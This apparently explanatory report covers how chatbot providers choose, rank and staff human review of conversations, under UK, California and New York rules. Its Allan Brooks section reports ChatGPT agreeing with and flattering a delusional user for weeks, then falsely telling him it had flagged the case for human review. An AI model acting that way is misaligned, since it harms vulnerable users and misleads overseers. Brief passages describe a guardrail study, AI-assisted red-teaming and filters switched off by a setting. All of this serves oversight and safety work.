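Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, publishes codes of practice on illegal content under the Online Safety Act. These codes address the resources behind moderation unusually directly. A company that follows them counts as complying with the corresponding duties, and one that chooses other measures must be able to show that they work.

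Some user-to-user services, where people encounter content from other users, are large, meaning they have more than seven million monthly UK users, or carry several kinds of risk. Under the codes, providers of these services must set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. They must resource moderation well enough to meet the targets, accounting for the languages their UK users speak and for sudden surges in demand, such as after a terrorist attack. They must also train their moderators.

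Britain's codes tie staffing to targets, which gives the regulator a benchmark that China's requirement for "appropriate" staffing lacks. If a British provider promises to assess urgent reports within an hour and regularly takes six, the regulator can tell from the provider's figures that it has too few reviewers or poor tools. However, providers choose their own targets, so a company can set one that it will easily meet. The codes also allow automated moderation and do not require people to make a minimum share of decisions.

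Whether the Act applies to a chatbot depends on how the service works. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers services on which users share AI-generated content with one another or make chatbots available to other users. It also covers generative AI tools that search across several websites or databases. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user and does no such search is outside those categories. The government said in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content, so providers should check the current scope before relying on this gap. Breaching the Act can bring fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

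Even if the Act covers a chatbot, its provider might not have to catch the heart-medicine error, because bad medical advice to an adult usually isn't illegal content.

### California's two companion laws

California regulates companion chatbots through two laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Looking ahead to 2026*, a summary by the law firm Olshan, describes a companion chatbot as one that can sustain a relationship across several interactions. This description depends on what the chatbot can do, so a general assistant that remembers its users may qualify even if its provider never calls it a companion. The law exempts some services, including customer service bots.

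Under SB 243, an operator (the law's word for a provider) must maintain a written protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm in order to offer a companion chatbot. The protocol must include a message that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the details on its website. Software can detect the words and display the message, so the law doesn't require a human reviewer, and it doesn't require an independent audit. According to Digital Policy Alert, operators must begin reporting the number of crisis referrals they issued to the state annually from 1 July 2027. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

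The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well the protocol works. A high number could mean that the chatbot detects most people in danger, or that it shows the message to many people who aren't.

SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further for users under 18. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable measures against the risks they find. If they can't establish a user's age, they must generally apply the protections for children to that user. By default, the chatbot must end a child's session after one hour and limit use to two hours a day, and only a parent can change those settings.

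An operator that admits children also needs a documented crisis response protocol. It must refer a child to a crisis service in good time, and do more if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. It then has two options, and must take at least one:

- It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, unless that would risk serious harm to the child. It must also tell the child that it is doing so.
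- It can give the child a simple way to connect directly to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent service.

The law says only that "the operator" determines whether a threat is credible or whether a parent might hurt the child. Nothing in the text stops an operator from leaving these decisions to a classifier, though they seem to call for a trained person. An operator can also avoid the harder judgement about the parents by choosing the helpline link every time. It must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, but that is too late to prevent the harm.

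The law's main check on all this is an independent audit. An operator must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. It also needs one before any substantial change that its own assessment links to a higher risk for children. The auditor examines whether the operator has followed its policies, how it tested its safeguards, and whether it has given senior staff responsibility for them and the power to act. An audit could therefore reveal that an operator isn't following its crisis protocol, even though the law doesn't say who must carry it out. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so many specialised companion services may go unaudited until then.

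Operators must also let third parties report incidents to them, so a teacher or relative could raise a case that the software missed. The law sets no deadline for responding.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost up to $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations, or their parents, can also sue.

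### New York's companion laws

New York's first AI companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, resembles SB 243. It took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Its main requirement, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), is a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. When the service detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis line or similar help. The law doesn't require a human reviewer or an audit.

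The provider's duty depends largely on what "reasonable" means. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't explain the word, apart from the referral to crisis services. A small provider could plausibly argue that a classifier and an automatic message are enough. The attorney general might argue that a large provider's efforts were unreasonable if it knew that its classifier missed many people in danger and had nobody look into it, but the text gives little guidance on who would win.

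*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, counts a service as an AI companion only if it remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for research, technical assistance or efficiency, which gives the provider of a general chatbot some room to argue that the law does not cover it. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

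The second law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is much stricter. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its new Article 48 covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in natural language. A research or customer service tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other subjects. The law bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, including output that promotes self-harm, flatters the user, or encourages them to keep conversations secret. Providers must check any user's age before offering these features.

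Article 48 limits what the chatbot may do and lets the provider decide how to comply. It doesn't require a reviewer, a protocol, an audit or a referral message, though the referral duty in Article 47 still applies to AI companions. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who finds it "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." Reviewers would have to draw that line every day, for example when deciding whether "great question" counts as flattery.

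One of the bans could make it harder to protect children. A companion may not use information about a minor's mental or physical health that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. A crisis may build over several days, and a system that can't use health information from Monday's conversation could misjudge Wednesday's. A provider might argue that a separate safety monitor isn't a feature of the companion, but the law has no express exception for one. California's restriction on memory, by contrast, exempts information that the operator needs to keep the child safe.

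The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the law doesn't specify whether each banned message is a separate violation. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot.

### The rules compared

| Regime | Services covered | Person required? | Time limit | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
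| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses from December 2027, regulated products from August 2028 | Yes, the deployer assigns people | None for stepping in | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | No | Serious incidents without undue delay | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, ban on abusive imagery | Systems that can generate the banned material | No, but safeguards must correct misuse | None | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
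| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms, except most small ones | Yes, for complaints | Timely handling | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | High-impact AI | Yes, to supervise | None | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order |
| UK Online Safety Act codes | Large or multi-risk user-to-user services | Trained moderators, alongside software | Targets the provider sets | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
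| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | No, a protocol and referral message | None | Private claims of at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots open to children | No, a protocol, referral and audit | Parents told as soon as practicable, if the operator chooses that option | Up to $15,000 per child for each violation |
| New York Article 47 | AI companions | No, a protocol and referral message | Referral upon detection | Up to $15,000 a day |
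| New York Article 48 | Most conversational generative AI, to protect minors | No | None | Up to $25,000 per violation |

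## Choosing which conversations a person reviews

The rules mostly leave providers to decide which conversations their reviewers read. If the selection misses a problem, a reviewer may never see it. Most providers look for cases in several ways and then rank them.

### How a conversation reaches a reviewer

The simplest tool is a keyword list, or blocklist, which flags any message that contains a listed word or phrase. It is fast and inexpensive, but it ignores context. A list that contains "overdose" would flag a pharmacology student's question about overdoses but miss a heart patient who asks about taking "another one" of their pills. Hash matching does a similar job for images. The provider computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image and compares it with those of known child abuse images. This rarely flags the wrong image, but it cannot recognise abuse images that haven't already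 been fingerprinted.

Classifiers can find material that is not on any list, and a provider can run them on the user's input, the model's output or both. An input classifier can stop a request before the model answers. An output classifier can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent question if it has been trained to recognise that kind of error. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each detecting one type of harm. They can trigger a response without human involvement, such as adding instructions that steer the model's answer.

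Software can also act first and leave the lasting decision to a reviewer. In 2024, when classifiers flagged a user's upload as a suspected child abuse image, OpenAI temporarily removed it and had a human moderator judge it.

The detection tools produce very different numbers of reports. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. Only 193 concerned other dangers, such as grooming or an imminent risk to a child. The totals don't show whether those dangers are rarer on the service or just harder to detect.

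User reports can reveal problems that no software is set up to detect, but only if the user notices the problem and the provider reads the report. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested user reporting in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to give harmful answers about suicide and eating disorders, and reported the 20 worst through OpenAI's form for EU users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company answered one report within two weeks, without identifying which one. CCDH counted replies, so OpenAI may have reviewed reports that it didn't answer. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI commits to reviewing reports as quickly as possible, but to telling people about enforcement only "as appropriate".

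A provider shouldn't rely on the category the user picks on the report form. OpenAI notes in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that its reviews sometimes found a different violation from the one reported, and sometimes none. If a provider prioritizes urgent cases only when the user picks the right category, some of those cases will wait in the ordinary queue.

A person may not review a flagged conversation. On its platform for developers, Microsoft may sample flagged prompts and answers and have an AI model review them instead of a human. Employees may review them if the model's confidence is too low in a complex case or if automated review is unavailable. For child sexual exploitation, OpenAI has described internal expert review that "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse", so those experts don't see abuse that the classifier misses.

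A technical fault can also keep flagged conversations out of the review queue. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors used Anthropic's models under a setting meant for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached review.

### Ranking by severity and urgency

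Cases in the queue should be ordered by severity, which is how bad the harm would be, and urgency, which is how soon it could happen. To account for severity, a provider can multiply the probability that a flag is right by a severity weight. If a threat to kill has a weight of 100 and spam has a weight of 2, a threat with a 30% probability of being real scores 30, while spam with a 95% probability scores 1.9. The threat should be reviewed first, even though it will usually turn out to be a false alarm. It should move up again if the user mentions tonight, because that makes the case more urgent.

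The choice should also depend on how likely a review is to help. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) distinguishes how risky an answer is from how much a review would achieve when reviewers can check only a limited number. One of its measures gives a review no credit unless a fixed rule exists for repairing the outcome. The heart patient's case should therefore come near the front while a warning could still help, but a month later it can wait behind cases where someone is still in danger.

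OpenAI prioritizes cases partly by reviewing them in stages. The first reviewers can lower a flag's priority, and a limited subset with signs of serious real-world harm goes to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. This reserves the most skilled staff for the hardest cases, but if an early reviewer dismisses a real threat, those staff won't see it.

### Ten million conversations a day

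A worked example shows how many cases these tools can produce. Its four inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

- The service handles 10 million conversations a day.
- One in 10,000 is seriously harmful.
- The classifier's recall is 90%.
- Its false positive rate is 0.1%.

The service then has 1,000 seriously harmful conversations a day. The classifier flags 900 of them and misses 100. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, or about 10,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers therefore receive about 10,900 cases a day, with a precision of about 8%. A reviewer opens about twelve cases for each harmful conversation among them, and may not recognise it. Reading all the flagged cases would take a large team.

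A classifier usually gives each conversation a score, and the provider sets the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones. The middle row of the table below is the example above. The recall and false positive rates in the other rows are also assumptions.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision | Harmful missed |
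|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.02% | 700 | about 2,000 | 26% | 300 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% | 100 |
| Low | 97% | 1% | 970 | about 100,000 | 1% | 30 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 200 more harmful conversations but adds 8,000 false alarms, or 40 for each one found. Lowering it again finds only 70 more and adds 90,000 false alarms, or nearly 1,300 for each. Reviewing that many false alarms might be justified for murder threats, but hardly for spam, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each type of harm. A provider could also use two thresholds for the same harm, showing a helpline number to everyone above the low one, which does little harm when the flag is wrong, and sending only the cases above the high one to a reviewer.

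The results are sensitive to the base rate, which the provider doesn't know. If only 1 in 100,000 conversations were harmful, the same classifier at the middle threshold would flag 90 harmful conversations and still flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so precision would fall below 1%.

They also depend on whether the classifier checks individual messages or whole conversations. The 0.1% here applies to whole conversations. If the classifier instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages, and each conversation had 20 messages, about 2% of harmless conversations would contain at least one flag, assuming the errors were independent. Reviewers would then receive almost 200,000 false alarms a day. Two vendors' false positive rates therefore can't be compared directly if one counts messages and the other counts conversations.

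False alarms also harm users when the provider acts on them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals. It overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, about one for every nine or ten appeals. We can't treat that as the error rate for all bans, because most banned users didn't appeal and those who did probably had better cases than average.

### What an automated check of answers costs

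Software can also review an answer before the user sees it. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how much this adds. They put Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement, around a small language model and tested the combination on 970 prompts. 720 were labelled harmful. The other 250 were safe, but many sounded dangerous, such as "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?"

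Jev first scored each prompt for harmfulness. The system blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 straight to the language model. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev scored that answer without seeing the prompt. The system withheld answers that scored 0.5 or more. Seventy-nine answers went through this second check.

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Safe prompts not answered, of 250 |
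|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 |
| Prompt check only, blocking at 0.5 | 17 | 27 |
| Prompt check with the 0.3 and 0.9 limits, no answer check | 47 | 4 |
| The same limits with the answer check | 40 | 10 |

The answer check therefore stopped seven answers to harmful prompts and six to safe ones. One of the researchers read all 13 blocked answers and found that seven contained harmful content and six were safe. One of the safe prompts asked how to stage a massacre for a TV show. Jev saw only the answer, not the prompt, which may have contributed to the mistake.

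The combined system refused far fewer safe prompts than the strict prompt check but answered more than twice as many harmful ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, although six of a random sample of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model were harmless.

These rates should not be applied to the example of 10 million conversations. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which makes precision look far better than it would in ordinary traffic. The safe prompts, however, were unusually confusing, so the rate of wrong refusals is probably too high. But even with so many harmful prompts, almost half of what the second check blocked was safe, and a provider should measure how often such a check blocks something safe before adding it.

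### Which cases to read when reviewers can't read them all

If the team in the example can read only 2,700 cases a day, it would naturally start with the highest scores. Under the assumptions in the table, those cases include 700 harmful conversations, more than any other selection of that size would be likely to contain. But reviewers then see only the kinds of harm the classifier already detects, and a harmful conversation with a score of 0.02 never reaches them. If the provider retrains the classifier on the reviewers' verdicts, the classifier gets better at detecting those same kinds of harm but not the kinds it misses.

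Reviewers can also start with the cases the classifier is least certain about. A person's judgement should add most there, because the classifier can handle many obvious cases alone. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), human experts checked an AI model's decisions about clinical trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence, and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. This is weak support for reviewing uncertain cases first, because the samples are small. Finding no errors in 24 decisions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, nearly the same as the rate found among the uncertain ones.

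Cases that software finds uncertain can also be hard for people. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) describes an answer that the software flagged as uncertain and that some human annotators found barely sufficient and others incomplete. A queue full of such cases needs clear policies and sometimes a second reviewer, so each case takes longer.

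The bigger problem with this approach is confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways of choosing which of a model's answers to financial questions a person should check. One uses the model's own estimate that its answer is true, and another uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. When reviewers could check 20% of answers, the probe caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors for one model and 12 points more for another, both of which tended to give definite answers too readily. For a third model, whose outputs already gave useful signs of uncertainty, the probe did no better than a combination of those signs. The paper covers financial errors rather than harmful chats, but the heart patient received this kind of confident wrong answer. A company that rents its model usually can't use a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal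 activity.

Random samples don't depend on any score, so they can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, but they are very poor at finding rare harms. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 conversations a day would include a seriously harmful one only about once every ten days. If the chatbot gave misleading medical advice in one conversation in 500, however, the same sample would include about two cases a day, even if no classifier covered medicine.

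If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful conversations could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 10,000. For a service with 10 million unflagged conversations a day, that would mean 3,000 missed each day. To learn about missed cases with less reading, a provider can take extra samples from just below the flagging threshold, where missed cases are more likely, and correct for the extra sampling when it estimates the total.

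Sorting cases by type of harm keeps a large volume of spam from crowding out a few threats, and lets a provider send each type to reviewers who understand it. It works poorly for harms that have no category, which may include a wrong dose.

Some providers employ people to look for such gaps, and AI can help them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping chatbot fail. With AI assistance, the share of successful attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks. But the AI's suggestions could also narrow what people tried next, and participants often accepted its verdicts with little change. So it seems wise to let people search without suggestions some of the time.

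Providers need a mixture of methods because each one misses something different. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which is about using AI to label text for research, describes a mixture that would be easy to adapt to reviewing conversations. A second model predicts which items the first has probably mislabeled, and people mostly check those, but 10% of the items they check are chosen at random. For rare, severe harms, a provider would also want to set aside some reviews for the highest-scoring conversations.

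### Harm that builds up over a long conversation

All of these methods can fail if they judge one message at a time. In May 2025, conversations with ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, held these beliefs for about three weeks before Google's chatbot Gemini helped him break free of them.

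Many of the messages in such a conversation would look harmless on their own. "You're onto something important" is ordinary encouragement for a student with a homework problem, but it becomes dangerous when a chatbot repeats it for weeks to someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can also become less reliable as a chat goes on.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran public classifiers over them that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with the user and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique.

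These percentages come from Adler's own analysis after the event. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, writes that OpenAI's "own safety tooling" repeatedly flags the messages, which is easy to misread as describing what happened inside the company in May. Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it used these classifiers on its service. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which could mean that OpenAI wasn't running the classifiers on live conversations, or that it was and nobody acted on the results. Neither account establishes that OpenAI's live systems flagged any of the messages.

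When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review and cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. A provider should test for such false claims, because a user who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it.

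Brooks also reported the problem to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm, and the team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He then asked for the case to go to the Trust & Safety or legal team and got a general message about AI errors. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and the result was no better. The support team needed staff who could recognise a serious case and a way for them to pass it on. A better classifier would not have fixed this part of the failure, because the team already had a detailed report from the user.

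The classifiers can help choose conversations for review only if they flag conversations like Brooks's much more often than ordinary ones. High percentages in one person's transcripts don't prove this, because ChatGPT might agree with most users much of the time, and the same test would then flag millions of ordinary chats. If the agreement classifier flags 85% of messages in conversations like Brooks's and an assumed 20% in ordinary ones, a single flag means little. Over 50 messages, though, an ordinary conversation would have about 10 flags and one like Brooks's about 42, so a provider could send conversations with more than 30 to a reviewer. In practice some harmless conversations would also exceed that limit, for example when a user asks for encouragement throughout.

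To monitor potentially harmful hacking and its models' use of computers, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account. This can expose an influence campaign whose individual requests all look innocent. Summaries take far less reading than full transcripts, but the later analysis misses any detail they leave out.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one chat to another for a limited time. In the company's tests of risk spread over several chats, safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often ChatGPT still responds badly. The summaries help ChatGPT respond more carefully rather than bring conversations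 to a reviewer. They also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they might miss a user like Brooks, whose delusions centred on mathematics and saving the world.

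## Staffing review around the clock

The example service with 10 million conversations a day sent its reviewers about 10,900 cases a day. The number of reviewers it needs depends on how long each case takes and how many hours each reviewer actually spends reading. People also use chatbots at night, so the provider has to decide who will respond then.

### From cases to people

Suppose that a case takes three minutes on average. With a few more assumptions, the sum runs as follows:

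- 10,900 cases at three minutes each make 545 hours of work a day.
- A reviewer reads for about six hours of an eight-hour shift, so 91 reviewers must work each day.
- Each works five days in seven, which raises the payroll to 127.
- Holidays, sickness and training take 15% of working time, so the provider needs about 150 people.

The total is proportional to the time per case and the number of cases. The table uses the three classifier thresholds from the earlier example.

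| Threshold | Cases a day | One minute each | Three minutes each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,700 | 12 people | 37 people | 124 people |
| Middle | 10,900 | 50 people | 150 people | 500 people |
| Low | about 101,000 | 460 people | 1,390 people | 4,620 people |

One minute may be enough to review spam, but ten minutes is far too little for a conversation like Allan Brooks's, which has a million words and would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A provider should therefore time its own reviewers on each type of harm before it settles on an average review time. In China, where the number of monitoring staff should match the scale of the service under the national standard, a provider could at least use this kind of calculation to explain the number it chose.

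Keeping one seat filled day and night takes about 4.9 people, because a week has 168 hours and someone on a 40-hour contract works about 34 of them after the same 15% absence. The seat is still empty during breaks, so if someone must be reading at every moment, the figure is closer to 6.6.

### Why averages mislead

A team of 150 has exactly enough capacity for the average day in the example, but it is too small because arrivals vary by hour. Spread evenly over 24 hours, these reviewers clear about 454 cases an hour. If 700 cases an hour arrive for six hours each evening, and fewer at other times, nearly 1,500 cases are waiting by the end of the evening. The newest will wait more than three hours if reviewers take them in order. The team then needs the other 18 hours of the day to clear the backlog.

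The provider can cover a regular peak by moving shifts, but random bursts are harder to cover because they happen even when the hourly average is steady. One reviewer who averages three minutes per case can clear 20 an hour. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 3 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 12 minutes at 80% busy, 27 at 90% and 57 at 95%. A reviewer's idle time at night may therefore be the reason urgent cases don't wait.

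Reviewers in larger teams need less idle time to respond quickly. When ten reviewers share one queue and are each busy 90% of the time, a case waits about 2 minutes on average, compared with 27 minutes for a single reviewer who is equally busy. Splitting a team by language or specialism loses much of this advantage. A lone Estonian-language reviewer needs far more idle time than a member of a large English-language team to respond equally fast.

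So it makes sense to give urgent cases their own small, lightly loaded team. If 5% of the 10,900 cases are urgent, about 23 arrive each hour, slightly more than one reviewer can handle. Two reviewers on duty bring the average wait under two minutes, and keeping both seats filled through breaks takes about 13 people. The other cases can wait for the day shift.

Published waiting times are usually far longer. TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today's coverage of the company's first report under the EU's hate speech code, so about one item in nine waited longer than a day. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a faster target for possible self-harm cases in which the company may alert someone the user has chosen. A person reviews every alert before it is sent, and the company aims to do this in under an hour.

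Averages and medians can hide slow responses at night. In its EU report for 2025, OpenAI gives median times to act on complaints, and prints "0 hours" when the median is 30 minutes or less. Half of the cases take longer than the median, and those might be the ones that arrive at night. A better test of night staffing is the wait for the slowest 5% of urgent cases, broken down by hour of arrival.

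### Three ways to cover the night

| Form of cover | Who responds | Harms it can answer in minutes | What usually waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full night team | Trained reviewers at one site | Threats, users in danger, dangerous answers that something has flagged | Languages that nobody on the shift reads |
| Teams in several time zones | Trained reviewers in their own daytime | The same harms, if the site on duty reads the language | Cases that need local knowledge or a colleague who has gone home |
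| On-call engineer with automatic holds | Software, then an engineer whom an alarm wakes | Matches with known abuse images, faults that affect many users | Anything that needs judgement about one person |

Teams in several time zones spare people from night work but don't reduce the number of staff needed. Filling one seat around the clock still takes about five people when three sites cover eight hours each. The sites also have to hand over unfinished cases at least twice a day, and a reviewer in Manila may not know which emergency service to suggest in rural Portugal.

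On-call cover is by far the cheapest option, since a handful of engineers can share it alongside their normal jobs. It suits a sudden fault, such as a new model version that starts giving dangerous answers to thousands of people, because the engineer can act on the service itself. But engineers usually aren't trained to judge whether a threat is real or a user is suicidal. A single confident wrong answer about heart medicine also probably won't set off the alarm that calls them.

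In an automatic hold, software blocks an output or pauses a conversation until a person has checked it. The hold takes effect in seconds, but in the example only about 8% of flagged conversations are harmful. If a third of the day's flags came during an eight-hour night, the service would hold about 3,600 conversations until morning, more than 3,300 of them harmless. Some of those users might be in distress and lose the only conversation they were having. Holds work best when the signal is rarely wrong, as with hash matches, or when a delay does little harm, as with an image for a party invitation.

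A large provider probably needs a small team on duty at all hours for urgent cases, an engineer on call for the controls that reviewers can't use, and ordinary review during the day. A company with ten employees can't keep even two seats staffed around the clock. It could hire a contractor to provide cover, or restrict the features it can't supervise at night.

### How many reviewers companies report

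Social media companies publish the best figures on review staffing, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staff. Chatbot providers disclose much less.

| Company | Date or period | Staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | First half of 2026 | About 5,900 EU moderators |
| TikTok | First half of 2026 | 3,738 EU moderators |
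| YouTube | Second half of 2025 | 6,024 moderators not assigned to a language |
| Character.AI | 30 September 2025 | 37 safety staff, including 16 moderators |
| Chai | 30 September 2025 | 6.5 safety staff, counting part of some engineers' time |
| Chub AI and Nomi | 30 September 2025 | No dedicated safety staff |

Moderator numbers at Meta and TikTok have fallen sharply. Meta reported about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026, according to Social Media Today. TikTok had 6,354 in October 2024, and Social Media Today reports that software now makes 94.1% of its removals without human review. The other removals, about 6 million in six months, involved a person.

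Moderator headcounts by language don't show how many people are working at a given hour, and they can count the same person more than once. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports for the second half of 2025 and found that a moderator who reads three languages may be counted three times. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators. Meta listed its entire team as proficient in English, though only 4% worked exclusively in it, and some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handled content from outside the EU. YouTube didn't explain what its 6,024 moderators listed without a language do. Smaller languages can have no dedicated moderators, as Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, reported of Maltese and Irish at TikTok in the first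 half of 2024.

The companion chatbot figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which can compel companies to answer. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists 16 moderators at Character.AI, of whom 11 are contractors and 5 are employees. That is enough to keep three on duty around the clock. On the assumptions used above, they could read about 1,170 three-minute cases a day. Character.AI confirmed 5,333 user reports about pornography, child sexual exploitation or self-harm in three months, or 58 a day, so it could probably keep up with reports, but it might not be able to read many of its classifiers' flags as well. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they shared the safety work, which makes continuous human cover practically impossible.

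OpenAI describes the reviewers of its self-harm alerts as a "small team of specially trained people". It gives no headcount or shift pattern in that announcement, and the cover letter to its 2025 EU report has no reviewer numbers either. OpenAI does publish some of the workload in *Trust & transparency*, which lists 126,597 reports sent to the US child protection centre between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. At ten minutes of one person's time each, these reports alone would occupy about 32 employees, not counting false alarms.

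The EU may soon require OpenAI to publish more about its moderation. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service that the EU has designated as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Designated services must publish moderation data twice a year, and the law firm Pinsent Masons gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. But the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function, and Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* presents it as an open question whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. The DSA's requirement to report the number of moderators by language is also written for platforms, not search engines, so OpenAI's reports may not include a headcount.

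### Training, authority and the strain of the work

The number of reviewers matters only if they can do the job. OpenAI reported for 2024 that staff trained on its policies made most of the individual decisions that could lead to an account closure, and that internal experts regularly checked their work and retrained them when they saw a pattern of mistakes. New reviewers need weeks of training and checks before they are reliable, so a provider can't handle a sudden surge by hiring more people.

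Night staff need more authority than day staff because there are fewer people to ask. If only a manager can approve a call to an emergency contact, a manager has to be on the night rota too. Contractors often have the least authority, since a provider may hesitate to give another company's employees access to its controls. Paying a vendor a fixed fee per case can also undermine the review, because the vendor earns more when its staff read faster. A provider that wants careful decisions should pay by the hour and measure accuracy.

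The work can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that the job had damaged their mental health. In the example, a reviewer reads 120 cases per shift, about ten of them seriously harmful. That comes to roughly 2,200 conversations a year about subjects such as child abuse, suicide or planned violence. Software that produces fewer false alarms doesn't necessarily help, because it allows a smaller team but makes a larger share of each reviewer's cases harmful. At the high threshold, where a quarter of flags are correct, the same reviewer would see about 31 harmful conversations per shift.

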